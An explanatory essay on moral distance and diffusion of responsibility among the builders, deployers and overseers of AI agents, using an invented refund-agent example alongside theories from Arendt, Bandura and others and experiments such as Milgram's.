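# Moral Distance and Diffusion of Responsibility Among People Who Build and Deploy AI Agents

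## Moral distance, shared responsibility and the people behind an AI agent

Moral distance is a separation in space, time, knowledge or organisation that weakens people's moral concern for those their actions affect. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each person feels less responsible because others share the act or could prevent the harm. Both ideas predate modern AI and were first applied to soldiers, officials and bystanders. They are now relevant to AI agents because one agent can act on thousands of people a day, while the people who build, set up and supervise it may never meet any of those affected.

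An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, code or payments. For example, a program that looks up a shop's order, decides whether the customer qualifies for a refund and sends the money is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents, selected partly for their impact and availability. To count as an agent, a system had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its surroundings, and cope with instructions that leave much unspecified. The power to change things matters most for questions of responsibility, because it lets an agent do harm directly. A chatbot's bad answer often does harm only when a person acts on it,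 and that person has a chance to notice the mistake.

### The people behind one action

Several people contribute to anything an agent does, even something as small as refusing a refund. A model developer trained the AI model. A framework author wrote the code that lets the model plan, call tools and remember earlier steps, and a plugin author wrote the connector to some outside system, such as a courier's delivery records. All of them are builders, as is anyone else who makes part of the agent or assembles the finished product. The deployer is the organisation or person who puts the agent to work on real tasks. The operator, who may also be the deployer, sets up and runs the particular agent, writing its instructions and granting its permissions. An overseer watches the agent's work and can sometimes stop it. The user is the person or business on whose behalf the agent acts. The person affected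 by the agent's actions may never have chosen to deal with an agent.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes much the same chain in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but also divides the deploying organisation by role. Executives decide what the agent may do, product teams build and test it, security teams guard it, and other employees rely on its output. "The deployer" can therefore mean dozens of people. Human oversight also varies widely, from approving every step to auditing a log afterwards. IMDA concedes that having so many participants ends up "diffusing accountability".

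Some companies also hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Combining roles removes some contracts from the chain, but it does not necessarily bring the engineer who trains the model any closer to the person it affects.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) treats the chain as a graph in which each point is a model or dataset and each arrow shows that one was used to make another. People who make a component usually know what went directly into it, and perhaps what came one step before that, but little beyond. Their control is also limited. Hopkins and colleagues call control "dispersed" at a component when someone upstream can make a change that no adjustment to that component could reverse. For example, a company that has tuned its product around a supplier's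 model may be unable to restore the old behaviour after an update.

When an AI system does one task, such as scoring loan applications, its developer and deployer often work together and can both foresee what might go wrong. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the conceptual distance between the developer's work and the eventual harm is much larger for a general-purpose model, which serves many purposes the developer did not choose.

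### Two sources of moral distance

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, divide moral distance into two kinds by source. Proximity distance comes from lack of contact, as when decision-makers do not see the people affected, act long before the consequences arrive, or come from a culture with different expectations. Bureaucratic distance comes from how organisations arrange work. Subordinates defer to superiors or to the software, each person handles only a fragment of a long process, and staff follow a rule so closely that they stop looking at the case in front of them.

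Their main example is Amazon's system for rating delivery drivers, which dismissed some of them by automated email. A human assessor might once have driven those routes, and would have had to talk to the driver before the dismissal. With the software, nobody has that conversation, which is proximity distance. The manager may also be unable to explain how the program reached its decision, which is bureaucratic distance. The distinction matters for remedies because meeting dismissed drivers might reduce the lack of contact, but it would not make the program easier to understand or give a junior manager the authority to overrule it.

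Villegas-Galaviz and Martin grant that distance can be useful, since an official who never meets the applicants has fewer chances to favour friends. Their conceptual paper draws on philosophy, sociology and reported cases, and they did not measure whether people who work on AI care less.

In an early experiment on diffusion of responsibility, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students overhear, through an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané offered three reasons: everyone present shares the duty to help, everyone shares the blame for not helping, and each person can suppose that somebody else is already doing something. The students who stayed in their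 rooms were not callous; many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Those in the larger groups also said that the presence of others had not affected what they did, although it plainly had. If builders are anything like these students, asking them is a poor way to find out whether a large team weakens their sense of responsibility.

Moral disengagement is what the psychologist Albert Bandura calls the ways people switch off self-blame while doing harm. In *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, a review of Bandura's book on the subject, Dahl and Waltzer (2018) quote his definition, "the selective suspension of morality for harmful activities", which lets people keep thinking well of themselves. Spreading responsibility around is one of the methods Bandura describes in *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002), so moral disengagement overlaps with diffusion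 of responsibility. Moral distance, by contrast, requires no self-deception. An engineer is distant from a customer if she has never heard that the customer was wrongly refused a refund. If she then reads the customer's complaint and decides that people who lose their receipts have only themselves to blame, she is disengaging.

### Feeling responsible, being responsible and being liable

Feeling responsible is a state of mind, which researchers can ask about or try to infer from what a person does next. Being morally responsible depends on whether others could fairly blame the person, and the usual tests are whether the person had some control over the outcome and whether they knew, or could have known, what they were doing. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who supervise AI systems, calls these the causal and epistemic conditions. They apply easily to a dangerous driver but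 less well to a model developer, because accounts of moral responsibility usually start from someone whose action has well-defined, direct consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains. Training a model that strangers will later connect to a payment system does not have such consequences.

Legal liability determines who must compensate the injured or bear a penalty. Employees may feel no guilt when their company is liable, or feel guilty when no court would hold them liable. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even though IMDA's framework is voluntary.

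Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements must be present, so a company that only publishes its agent's error rate is transparent but not yet accountable for the errors, because no particular body can question it and act on the answer. Bovens sets aside the looser use of the word to mean a sense of responsibility. Accountability in his narrow sense is an external arrangement, and it can affect someone who feels no responsibility. A forum judges what people have already done, but Bovens notes that people who expect to face one often adjust their conduct beforehand. Accountability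 rules would have to rely on this anticipation to change how builders work.

### An invented example

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to settle refund requests for the shops that sell through it. If the agent handles 200,000 requests a month and wrongly refuses 0.5% of them, 1,000 people a month don't get refunds they are owed.

Suppose also that the errors arise when a courier's record is late. The plugin returns an empty field, which the model treats as a sign that nothing went wrong with the delivery. The operator's instructions tell the agent to refuse whenever it finds no fault, and the framework's default settings let refusals go out without anyone's approval. None of these choices looks reckless by itself.

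| Party | What they see of the 1,000 people | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Almost nothing; without the order records, a wrong refusal looks like a right one | How the model treats missing information, for every business that uses it |
| Framework author | Bug reports, if a deployer files any | The default, so that a refusal waits for approval |
| Plugin author | At most a count of empty fields | The empty field, which could be an error message |
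| Deployer | Complaint totals, and the error rate if someone has measured it | The refund policy, the staffing, the suppliers, and whether to use an agent at all |
| Operator | Logs of single cases, if the product keeps them and someone reads them | The instructions and the rule for when to ask a person |
| Overseer | The few cases that land in the review sample | Those cases, but perhaps not the instructions |
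| User (the shop) | A refund that it did not have to pay | The single case, by paying anyway |
| Person affected | Their own case | Nothing, unless they find someone who will hear an appeal |

How many wrong refusals the overseer sees depends heavily on a small design choice about which decisions to sample. If the overseer reads 400 decisions a month, picked at random from all 200,000, about two will be wrong refusals, and in roughly one month in seven there will be none. If the agent refuses one request in ten, all 1,000 errors are among 20,000 refusals, and 400 cases picked at random from the refusals alone would contain about 20. The overseer would then see about ten times as many of the people who lost money, with the same amount of reading.

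People who make and use real products lack similar information. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets a business assemble agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use these agents, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Of the 30 agents in the index at the end of 2025, 12 either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. For 21 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI, so a refused customer might not know that an agent had made the decision. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users tend to know most about how they will use a system but may know little about its weaknesses, so nobody in the chain has all the relevant information.

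In the refund case, the plugin author, the model developer, the framework author and the operator could each have prevented most of the errors alone. Like the bystanders, each therefore had some reason to assume that another would deal with the problem, so this overlap may add less safety than one might expect.

### Three claims and a rival explanation

Concern about moral distance in AI combines three claims, and the evidence for them is of very different kinds.

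The easiest claim to show is that builders and deployers are distant from the harm their agents do. Staufer and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues document how little each party can see, although they describe products and companies rather than anyone's state of mind. A second claim, that this distance changes how people behave, is psychological. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin give reasons to expect it, but only evidence about behaviour can establish it, and evidence about students or soldiers applies to builders only by analogy. The remaining claim is that better design or better rules can counteract the effect. IMDA sensibly recommends human approval before irreversible actions and a clear division of duties, but its recommendation is not evidence that these measures work.

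The same failures could occur when builders care a good deal about the people their agents affect but lack the power to do much for them. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a company may be unable to meet its own design goals without changing its supplier. Such a change can be expensive once a product depends on one model's quirks, a form of lock-in that *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a related danger in software providers' habit of passing risk management on to their users, which leaves responsibility "decoupled from practical control". The same thing can happen inside a company to an overseer who reads the complaints but has no say over the instructions.

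Distance and lack of power can affect different people in the same chain. Either would explain why the 1,000 wrong refusals continue month after month, but they call for different remedies. If distance is the cause, showing the complaints to the operator, who already has the authority to rewrite the instructions, should reduce the number of wrong refusals. If lack of power is the cause, showing the overseer more complaints will only make the job more distressing, and the refusals will continue until someone gives the overseer the authority to change the instructions or halt the agent.

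## Theories of how organised work separates people from harm

Most theories of how organisations separate people from the harm they cause began as attempts to explain state violence, above all the Holocaust. Building a refund agent is very different from organising a massacre, and the harm agents do is mostly accidental. The theories are still useful here because they mainly concern how organisations divide, approve and describe work, which software companies also do.

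### Bureaucracy and rule by Nobody

Hannah Arendt (1969) called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" in *Reflections on Violence*, an essay for The New York Review of Books. Its decisions bind the people under it as firmly as a tyrant's would, but those people find "nobody left with whom one could argue" and nobody to hear their grievances. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022) explains the phrase as thousands of people doing their assigned duties while no one is ultimately responsible for the result.

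A customer whom the refund agent has wrongly refused might be told, truthfully, that the shop did not make the decision, that the marketplace's support staff cannot change it, and that the model developer has never heard of the order. Arendt described a condition in which everyone is equally powerless, so her idea is at least as consistent with builders lacking the power to act as with distance weakening their concern.

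Arendt did not think that the system excused anyone. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she replied to critics of her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She objected to the idea of collective German guilt because "where all are guilty, no one is", which in practice whitewashed the people who had actually done something. She valued courts because they judge persons instead of systems or historical trends. On this view, a company that responds to an incident by declaring that everyone shares the blame would be protecting whoever was actually responsible.

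The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), emphasised distance and the pressures of the job. He argued that people find it hard to hurt someone within reach, easier to hurt someone they see only from afar, and easiest to hurt someone they neither see nor hear. Officials also learn to look for the cheapest and most efficient solution, measured in units that apply equally to people and objects. Their superiors judge them on how well they carry out the task, and that judgement comes to matter more to their self-respect than any other. Officials can therefore contribute to harm while working very conscientiously.

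If Bauman is right, a team that sees customers only as a number on a dashboard will treat a rise in wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 0.6% as a small fault to fix when time allows. At the invented marketplace, that rise means 200 more people a month don't get their money. The effect should be strongest where managers reward speed and low costs and performance reviews don't cover wrongful refusals.

In *The policy context of torture*, the social psychologist Kelman (2005) describes three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation relieves people of making their own moral choice, because someone in authority seems to have made it for them. Routinisation reduces the work to steps so regular that people have no occasion to ask what it is for. Dehumanisation excludes the victims from the community of people who are owed moral consideration.

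Routinisation applies most easily to agent development. An engineer who closes forty tickets a week has little reason to pause at the one that changes what the agent does when a record is missing. Dehumanisation applies least well, because Kelman was writing about prisoners whom a state had declared its enemies, and nobody at the marketplace thinks of its customers that way.

Kelman observed that doctors who took part in torture, for instance by checking that a victim could survive it, made it look more legitimate. Authorisation through a legal or safety review could have a similar effect on an engineer with doubts about a launch, who may conclude that better-qualified people have already settled the question. If so, adding reviewers might catch more faults but make each engineer less likely to report one.

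Kelman also replaced the question "who is responsible?" with "who is responsible for what?" Torturers are responsible for what they do, even under orders. Their superiors are responsible for the policies they set and for overseeing how those policies are carried out. Ignorance is generally no defence for superiors, because knowing is part of their job. In the refund case, the operator would be responsible for the instruction to refuse whenever no fault appears. An executive who set a target for refusals and never asked how the agent met it would be responsible for both the target and the failure to ask.

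### The objection from committed perpetrators

Later evidence has weakened Arendt's most famous example, Eichmann. At his trial in Jerusalem, she saw thoughtlessness where others expected a monster. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2014) drew on his writings and taped conversations from his years in hiding in Argentina, where he spoke among sympathisers as a proud and committed Nazi. On that evidence, the dull functionary he presented in court was largely a performance.

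Mastroianni, a former research psychologist in the US Army, considers obedience too narrow an explanation of the Holocaust. The perpetrators ranged from economists who planned mass starvation to ordinary soldiers, and they often acted without duress or any apparent pressure to conform.

Theorists of organised harm have partly allowed for participants who are committed to the work. Kelman counts even eager and inventive torture as a "crime of obedience" if the torturers have good reason to believe that their superiors approve. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, pointed out that a mindless functionary would work only when told to, so a good functionary needs a strong sense of duty rooted in ideology. According to Crooked Timber's *The Epic Bureaucrat* (2015), even Arendt did not always picture the bureaucrat as soulless, and at her sharpest she saw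 that political ambition also works in and through a bureaucracy. Psychologists still debate whether people commit extreme violence because they have stopped caring about the victims or care intensely about something else, such as a sacred value. Ginges, in *The social psychology of extreme violence*, argues that both happen together.

The claim about organisations still holds. Divided labour lets a committed minority enlist many people who would never have volunteered, whether or not anyone at the top is thoughtless. But people who do harm from a desk have not necessarily failed to think about it. Some agent builders presumably believe that their product will do a great deal of good, and they may know all about the wrong refusals and accept them for the sake of that good, in which case showing them the complaints would tell them nothing new.

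### Bandura's eight mechanisms

In Bandura's account, people disengage morally by redescribing what they did, playing down their own part in it, ignoring its effects, or thinking less of the victims. The table lists the eight mechanisms, and all its examples are invented.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Invented illustration from agent development |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "Quick refunds for everyone else are worth a few mistakes" |
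| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm a harmless name | A wrongful refusal becomes a "suboptimal resolution" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | "The old call centre got more of them wrong" |
| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as an authority's | "Management told us to ship with approvals switched off" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Points to the many others involved, or to a small share of the work | "I only wrote the courier plugin" |
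| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoids, minimises or disputes the evidence of harm | The team leaves complaints off the launch dashboard |
| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing those affected as people with feelings | Customers become "ticket volume" |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims or the circumstances responsible | "They should have photographed the parcel" |

Several of these remarks could be true. The old call centre may have made more mistakes, and the plugin author did write only the plugin. Someone making an excuse and someone describing the job accurately can use the same words. Researchers who look for moral disengagement in interviews with engineers therefore need to find out what each speaker could have done about the harm, so that they don't count powerless people as callous.

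The closest parallel to an AI supply chain in Bandura's paper is the arms trade. An American dealer named Terpil sold weapons and torture equipment to despots, and he depended on a network of respectable businesses that made, stored, licensed and shipped the goods. Each contributor could feel like a decent person doing an ordinary job. Bandura also quotes a gun-industry executive who argued that nobody can design a product and guarantee who will get it. The developer of a general-purpose model could make the same argument. It is correct about design, but it leaves out the choice of whom to supply. New York City sued gun makers over that choice, accusing them of oversupplying shops in states with lax laws, knowing that traffickers would resell the guns elsewhere.

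Bandura expected disengagement to come most easily to people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor face the victim. At the marketplace, that might be a product manager who turns an executive's target into a specification. People at the top can protect themselves by not asking questions whose answers would incriminate them. Disengagement tends to happen gradually. A prison guard who strapped down prisoners' legs at 126 executions recalled that he used to think about it when he got home, until in the end "it was just another job". Builders' standards might slip similarly if they accept slightly more errors in each release of an agent than in the one before.

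### Many hands, bugs and scapegoats

In a 1980 essay on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the outcome. If all forty people behind an agent felt guilty about its wrong refusals, a customer would still struggle to work out which of them to complain to. *A Tech Blame Game*, from the New England Board of Higher Education, warns against searching for one culprit when a group has caused harm, because the search can hide serious faults and make a scapegoat of whoever it turns up.

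The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, re-examines those barriers for machine learning. In 1996 the contributors already included teams writing separate modules, the makers of other programs the software relied on, and hardware suppliers. Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, define the task and tune the model. When a developer starts from a pre-trained model, everyone who contributed to that model is involved too. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing the resulting harms as a technical challenge that engineers can tackle. For agents, tracing would at least require a record of the model version, instructions and tool results that led to each action.

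Bugs are a barrier to accountability when people treat them as a natural hazard of programming that is no one's fault. Which bugs count as inevitable depends on the tools, since an error that a new debugger would have caught starts to look like negligence. Machine learning lets more errors pass as inevitable, because even a good model makes some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it does that well in use, its developers can say they expected the wrong diagnoses, and if it does much worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. The marketplace could likewise call its wrong refusals a tolerable error rate, although the plugin author could prevent most of them.

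A computer most easily becomes a scapegoat when it does a job that a person used to be responsible for. Nissenbaum compared blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions. AI agents are even more tempting to blame, because people already say that they "decide" and "refuse". Bandura noted how much grammar can help people avoid responsibility, and quoted a driver who told the police that a telephone pole was approaching and had struck his car. An incident report that contains only the statement "the agent deleted the records" has much the same structure, because it names an actor that can't be held responsible.

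Ownership without liability means that companies own and profit from software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, often in terms of service that customers accept with a click. This barrier can exist even when everyone knows whose component failed, because under the contract someone else may still bear the loss.

### Where the blame goes

When a failure becomes public, blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over it. In the refund case, the overseer is the obvious candidate because her name is on the review log, even though she sees perhaps two of the month's errors.

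An article on AIhub adds that people in this position make the constant small corrections that prevent most failures, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. It connects their situation with moral injury, the harm people suffer when institutions force them to witness or take part in wrongs they cannot prevent. Theories of distance would lead researchers to look only for people who feel too little responsibility, and so to overlook an overseer with a moral injury, who feels too much for the control she has.

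An accountability sink is an arrangement in which nobody can be held responsible for a decision. The economist Dan Davies introduced the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), with the example of an airline employee who has to tell passengers that their flight is not leaving. The employee cannot change the policy behind the decision, and the passengers' anger never reaches the people who could. An AI agent that sends refusals from a no-reply address would serve the same function well. Inquiries such as the one into Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, have to reconstruct afterwards who decided what. A company can have an accountability sink for everyday complaints and also a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame despite having little control, for failures that attract press coverage.

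### Is nobody responsible, or are too many people?

All of these accounts assume that somebody is responsible, even if that person is hard to find. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines nobody is. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so its manufacturer and operator can no longer predict it, even in principle, and they lack the control and knowledge that responsibility usually requires. Blaming them would be unjust, and traditional ideas of responsibility identify nobody else to blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

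Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. The argument begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and put it down to bad luck, he would wrong the parents a second time. Although he is not to blame, he owes them an account of what happened, including that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

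Many of the people behind an AI system meet both conditions, and sharing responsibility does not reduce it. If two assassins fire at once and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death. A backup that was never used is different, because it caused nothing. In practice, there are too many responsible people to hold them all answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

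Part of the dispute is about what responsibility means. Matthias asked whom it would be fair to blame, and Kiener asks who owes an explanation, so dozens of people might owe an explanation even if nobody deserves blame. Kiener anticipates this reply and asks why anyone would still need blame once victims can get proper answers, unless those answers reveal a fault. One reason is that a company could explain itself courteously to every customer it refused and still go on refusing them.

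Agents that create other agents are a hard case for both views. Suppose the refund agent has a backlog of 10,000 requests. It creates 20 subagents to handle 500 requests each, and each subagent divides its share among five workers that it creates. If one subagent tells its workers to refuse whenever the evidence is incomplete, they apply a rule that no person wrote or read to 500 customers' requests.

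Nobody foresaw that instruction, which makes Matthias's argument look strong here, but the operator could have foreseen that agents writing instructions for one another would sometimes write bad ones. Someone who lets a fierce dog off the lead can likewise foresee that it may bite without knowing whom. A person decided to let agents spawn other agents, and the people who wrote the framework decided whether to limit this and whether to keep the instructions on file. Any gap in responsibility would cover only the wording of that one instruction, not the decision to let agents write instructions unchecked.

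Kiener's view handles this case better, because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular harm. All 121 agents run on the same model, framework and permissions, so the same people would be responsible for all of them, and the number of responsible people grows only if a subagent calls on another company's agent or tool. The weak point of Kiener's view is the assumption that everyone who develops or uses AI has a duty to guard against the risks that normally go with it. It is far from obvious that a volunteer who gave away a framework years ago owes this duty to a stranger who wants a refund.

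The dilemma may also be less severe than it sounds. Kiener allows that people with more responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that victims may properly approach them first. Starting with the operator who permitted the spawning would then not be arbitrary. Kiener also suggests that people can take responsibility by declaring it, which permits others to hold them answerable without injustice. A deployer could make this declaration before launch.

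### How often, how strongly and in whom

These theories don't show what people who build AI agents feel or do. The theorists mostly started from cases where harm had already happened: Kelman from the massacre at My Lai and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, Bandura from atrocities, arms dealing and tobacco, and Elish from accidents. Hospitals and airlines also divide their work among hundreds of people who follow procedures, and many of them are very safe. To find out how often divided work leads to neglect, researchers would also have to count the organisations where it doesn't.

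The strength of the effect is just as uncertain. If the plugin author leaves the empty field as it is, distance from the customers may be most of the reason or hardly any of it. A deadline and a manager who won't approve the change could also explain it, and either explanation would seem plausible in hindsight.

The theories make different, testable predictions about who would feel least responsible. Bauman's account suggests the people furthest from the customers, such as the model developer, and Bandura's suggests the intermediaries. Elish's overseer may feel more responsible than their control warrants, and Arendt's "Nobody" could include people who care a great deal but cannot act. A study could compare builders who have the same authority to change an agent but different amounts of contact with its customers, and record what they do when they learn that the agent has harmed someone.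 This would be a better test than asking builders whether they feel responsible, which would not distinguish between the theories.

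## Experiments on distance and shared responsibility between people

In his obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram gave participants the same power to hurt a stranger but varied how much contact they had with him. This is close to the comparison needed to test Bauman's theory, although none of the participants built anything. Each participant acted as a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake in a memory test. The shocks began at 15 volts and rose in 15-volt steps to 450, and an experimenter told anyone who hesitated to go on. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

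### Distance and orders in Milgram's experiments

Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment, most of them with 40 participants. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the results from his handwritten data sheets. Five of the versions are directly relevant to distance.

| Position of the teacher and the learner | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
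| Separate rooms, and the learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Separate rooms, and the teacher hears screams | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Separate rooms, and somebody else works the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

Obedience fell by more than half from when the learner was silent in another room to when the teacher was holding the learner's hand. Most of that drop came when the two were put in the same room. Hearing the learner scream through a wall made a difference of one person in 40. This suggests that hearing from the people affected may have much less effect than being with them, though the groups were too small to be sure.

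The participants who left the switches to somebody else most resemble the author of a courier plugin. They read out the test questions, a necessary part of the procedure, while an apparent fellow volunteer gave the shocks. Seeing this colleague comply may partly explain the 92.5% figure. By contrast, when two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went to 450 volts.

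Distance alone did not make people cruel. In one version, Milgram kept the learner in the other room but let the teachers choose the shock level, and one teacher in 40 gave the maximum shock. In another, the experimenter gave his instructions and then left, and 9 of 40 did. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a re-examination by psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, who likewise found that obedience rose when the experimenter was closer and fell when the learner was closer. Distance from the learner seems to have weakened people's resistance to pressure from another source, which in a software company might be a launch date.

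A relationship with the learner could also offset the effect of physical distance. When the learner was a friend or relative, again in a separate room, 3 of 20 participants continued to the maximum shock.

### Whether the participants believed it

Many of Milgram's participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. His own notes suggest that some versions of the experiment were hard to take seriously, and Haslam and colleagues had no measure of which participants believed in the shocks. Doubt could explain part of the distance effect. A man who hears recorded-sounding screams from next door can more easily doubt the shocks than one who is forcing a stranger's hand onto a metal plate. If the doubters were mostly in the separate-room versions, obedience would rise with distance even if distance had no effect on concern for the learner.

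Tape recordings show that the experimenter also often went beyond the four set phrases that Milgram's published procedure allowed for urging people on. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of social psychology's classic studies, cites archival work suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance and reported the results selectively. It still accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behavior. Changes to the procedure cast more doubt on the well-known 65% compliance figure than on the differences between versions, unless the experimenter pushed harder in some versions than in others.

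Two other psychologists, Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher, accept that people kept giving shocks but disagree about why. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012) and related papers, they argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the science worthwhile, which they call "engaged followership". With a colleague, they asked psychologists and students to rate how much a teacher in each of 15 versions of the experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected the teacher to identify more with the experimenter.

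On this account, an engineer who ships a doubtful agent may be like a volunteer for a cause she believes in, and calling her obedient would explain her conduct poorly. Contact with customers could also have only a limited effect, because it would leave her employer's influence unchanged. In Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's analysis, the features of the experiment that concerned the authority predicted obedience about as well as those that concerned the victim.

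Researchers can no longer run the full procedure ethically, so they usually stop at 150 volts, around the point where the learner first demands to be let out. In 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger found that 70% of participants were ready to go past that point, versus 82.5% in the comparable version of Milgram's experiment. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a Polish study in which 36 of 40 participants in the standard role went to 150 volts. Both studies confirm that people still comply, but they kept the learner behind a wall and did not test what happens when the learner is closer.

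Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, dealt with the problem of disbelief by removing the deception, so all participants knew that the learner was a computer-generated woman. Those who could see and hear her still tended to react as though she were real, while a comparison group interacted with her only through text. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to reduce distance through a screen, since visible distress affected people who knew it wasn't real.

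### Killing insects by remote control

Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes an experiment by Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, who wanted to know whether drones make killing easier. Each of 317 students received ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and the controls of a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students were told to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten. The machine was fake, and the ladybirds survived. Some students sat two feet from it, and the others watched and listened over a video link.

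The students on the video link killed more. It made no significant difference how far away they thought the machine was, even when they believed it was on the other side of the country. This surprised Rutchick, according to the university's own report, CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). If the finding holds more widely, a customer seen only on a dashboard is as remote to the person watching it when they live in the next street as when they live overseas.

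Students who killed more also reported fewer negative feelings about it. That could mean killing became easier with repetition, or that people who already didn't mind killed more. The main result could also simply reflect that sitting next to a grinder is unpleasant. Still, unlike Milgram's teachers after the first few shocks, these students had nobody telling them to continue once they had killed two.

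### Construal level theory

Distance might matter because, according to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or socially remote. Someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and celebration, but the day before the wedding, they think about what to wear. If the same is true of builders, they would think of distant customers as a refund rate and of nearby ones as people short of money.

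The theory has replicated badly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The questionnaire asks people to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of an everyday action. For example, making a list can be described as writing things down or as getting organised. An influential early study had found that distance in time raised abstraction by 0.92 standard deviations, but the new estimate was 0.08. For distance in space, the estimate fell from 0.55 to 0.04. How likely an event was had almost no effect. Social distance made people's answers more concrete, the reverse of the prediction, but this effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues controlled for how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

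*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in the same journal, objects that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations and manipulations were poor. It includes a reanalysis and a new study that both find an effect of distance in time. These objections to the project are fair, but they do not explain the failures in a separate one. In *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk to the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, researchers reported that 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory failed to replicate when repeated with two and a half times the original numbers of participants.

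Milgram's and Rutchick's results do not depend on the theory, because both studies measured what people did. The failures weaken the argument that remote engineers neglect customers because they think about them abstractly. They also weaken the argument that vivid, concrete descriptions would end the neglect by making that thinking less abstract.

### When one helper is enough

In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, 85% of students who thought they were the only listener reported the emergency, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. These are rates for each person, but the victim needs only one person to help. If listeners act independently, the chance of that hardly changes with the number of listeners. With two people who each help with probability 0.62, it is 1 − 0.38², or 86%. With five people at 0.31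 each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%.

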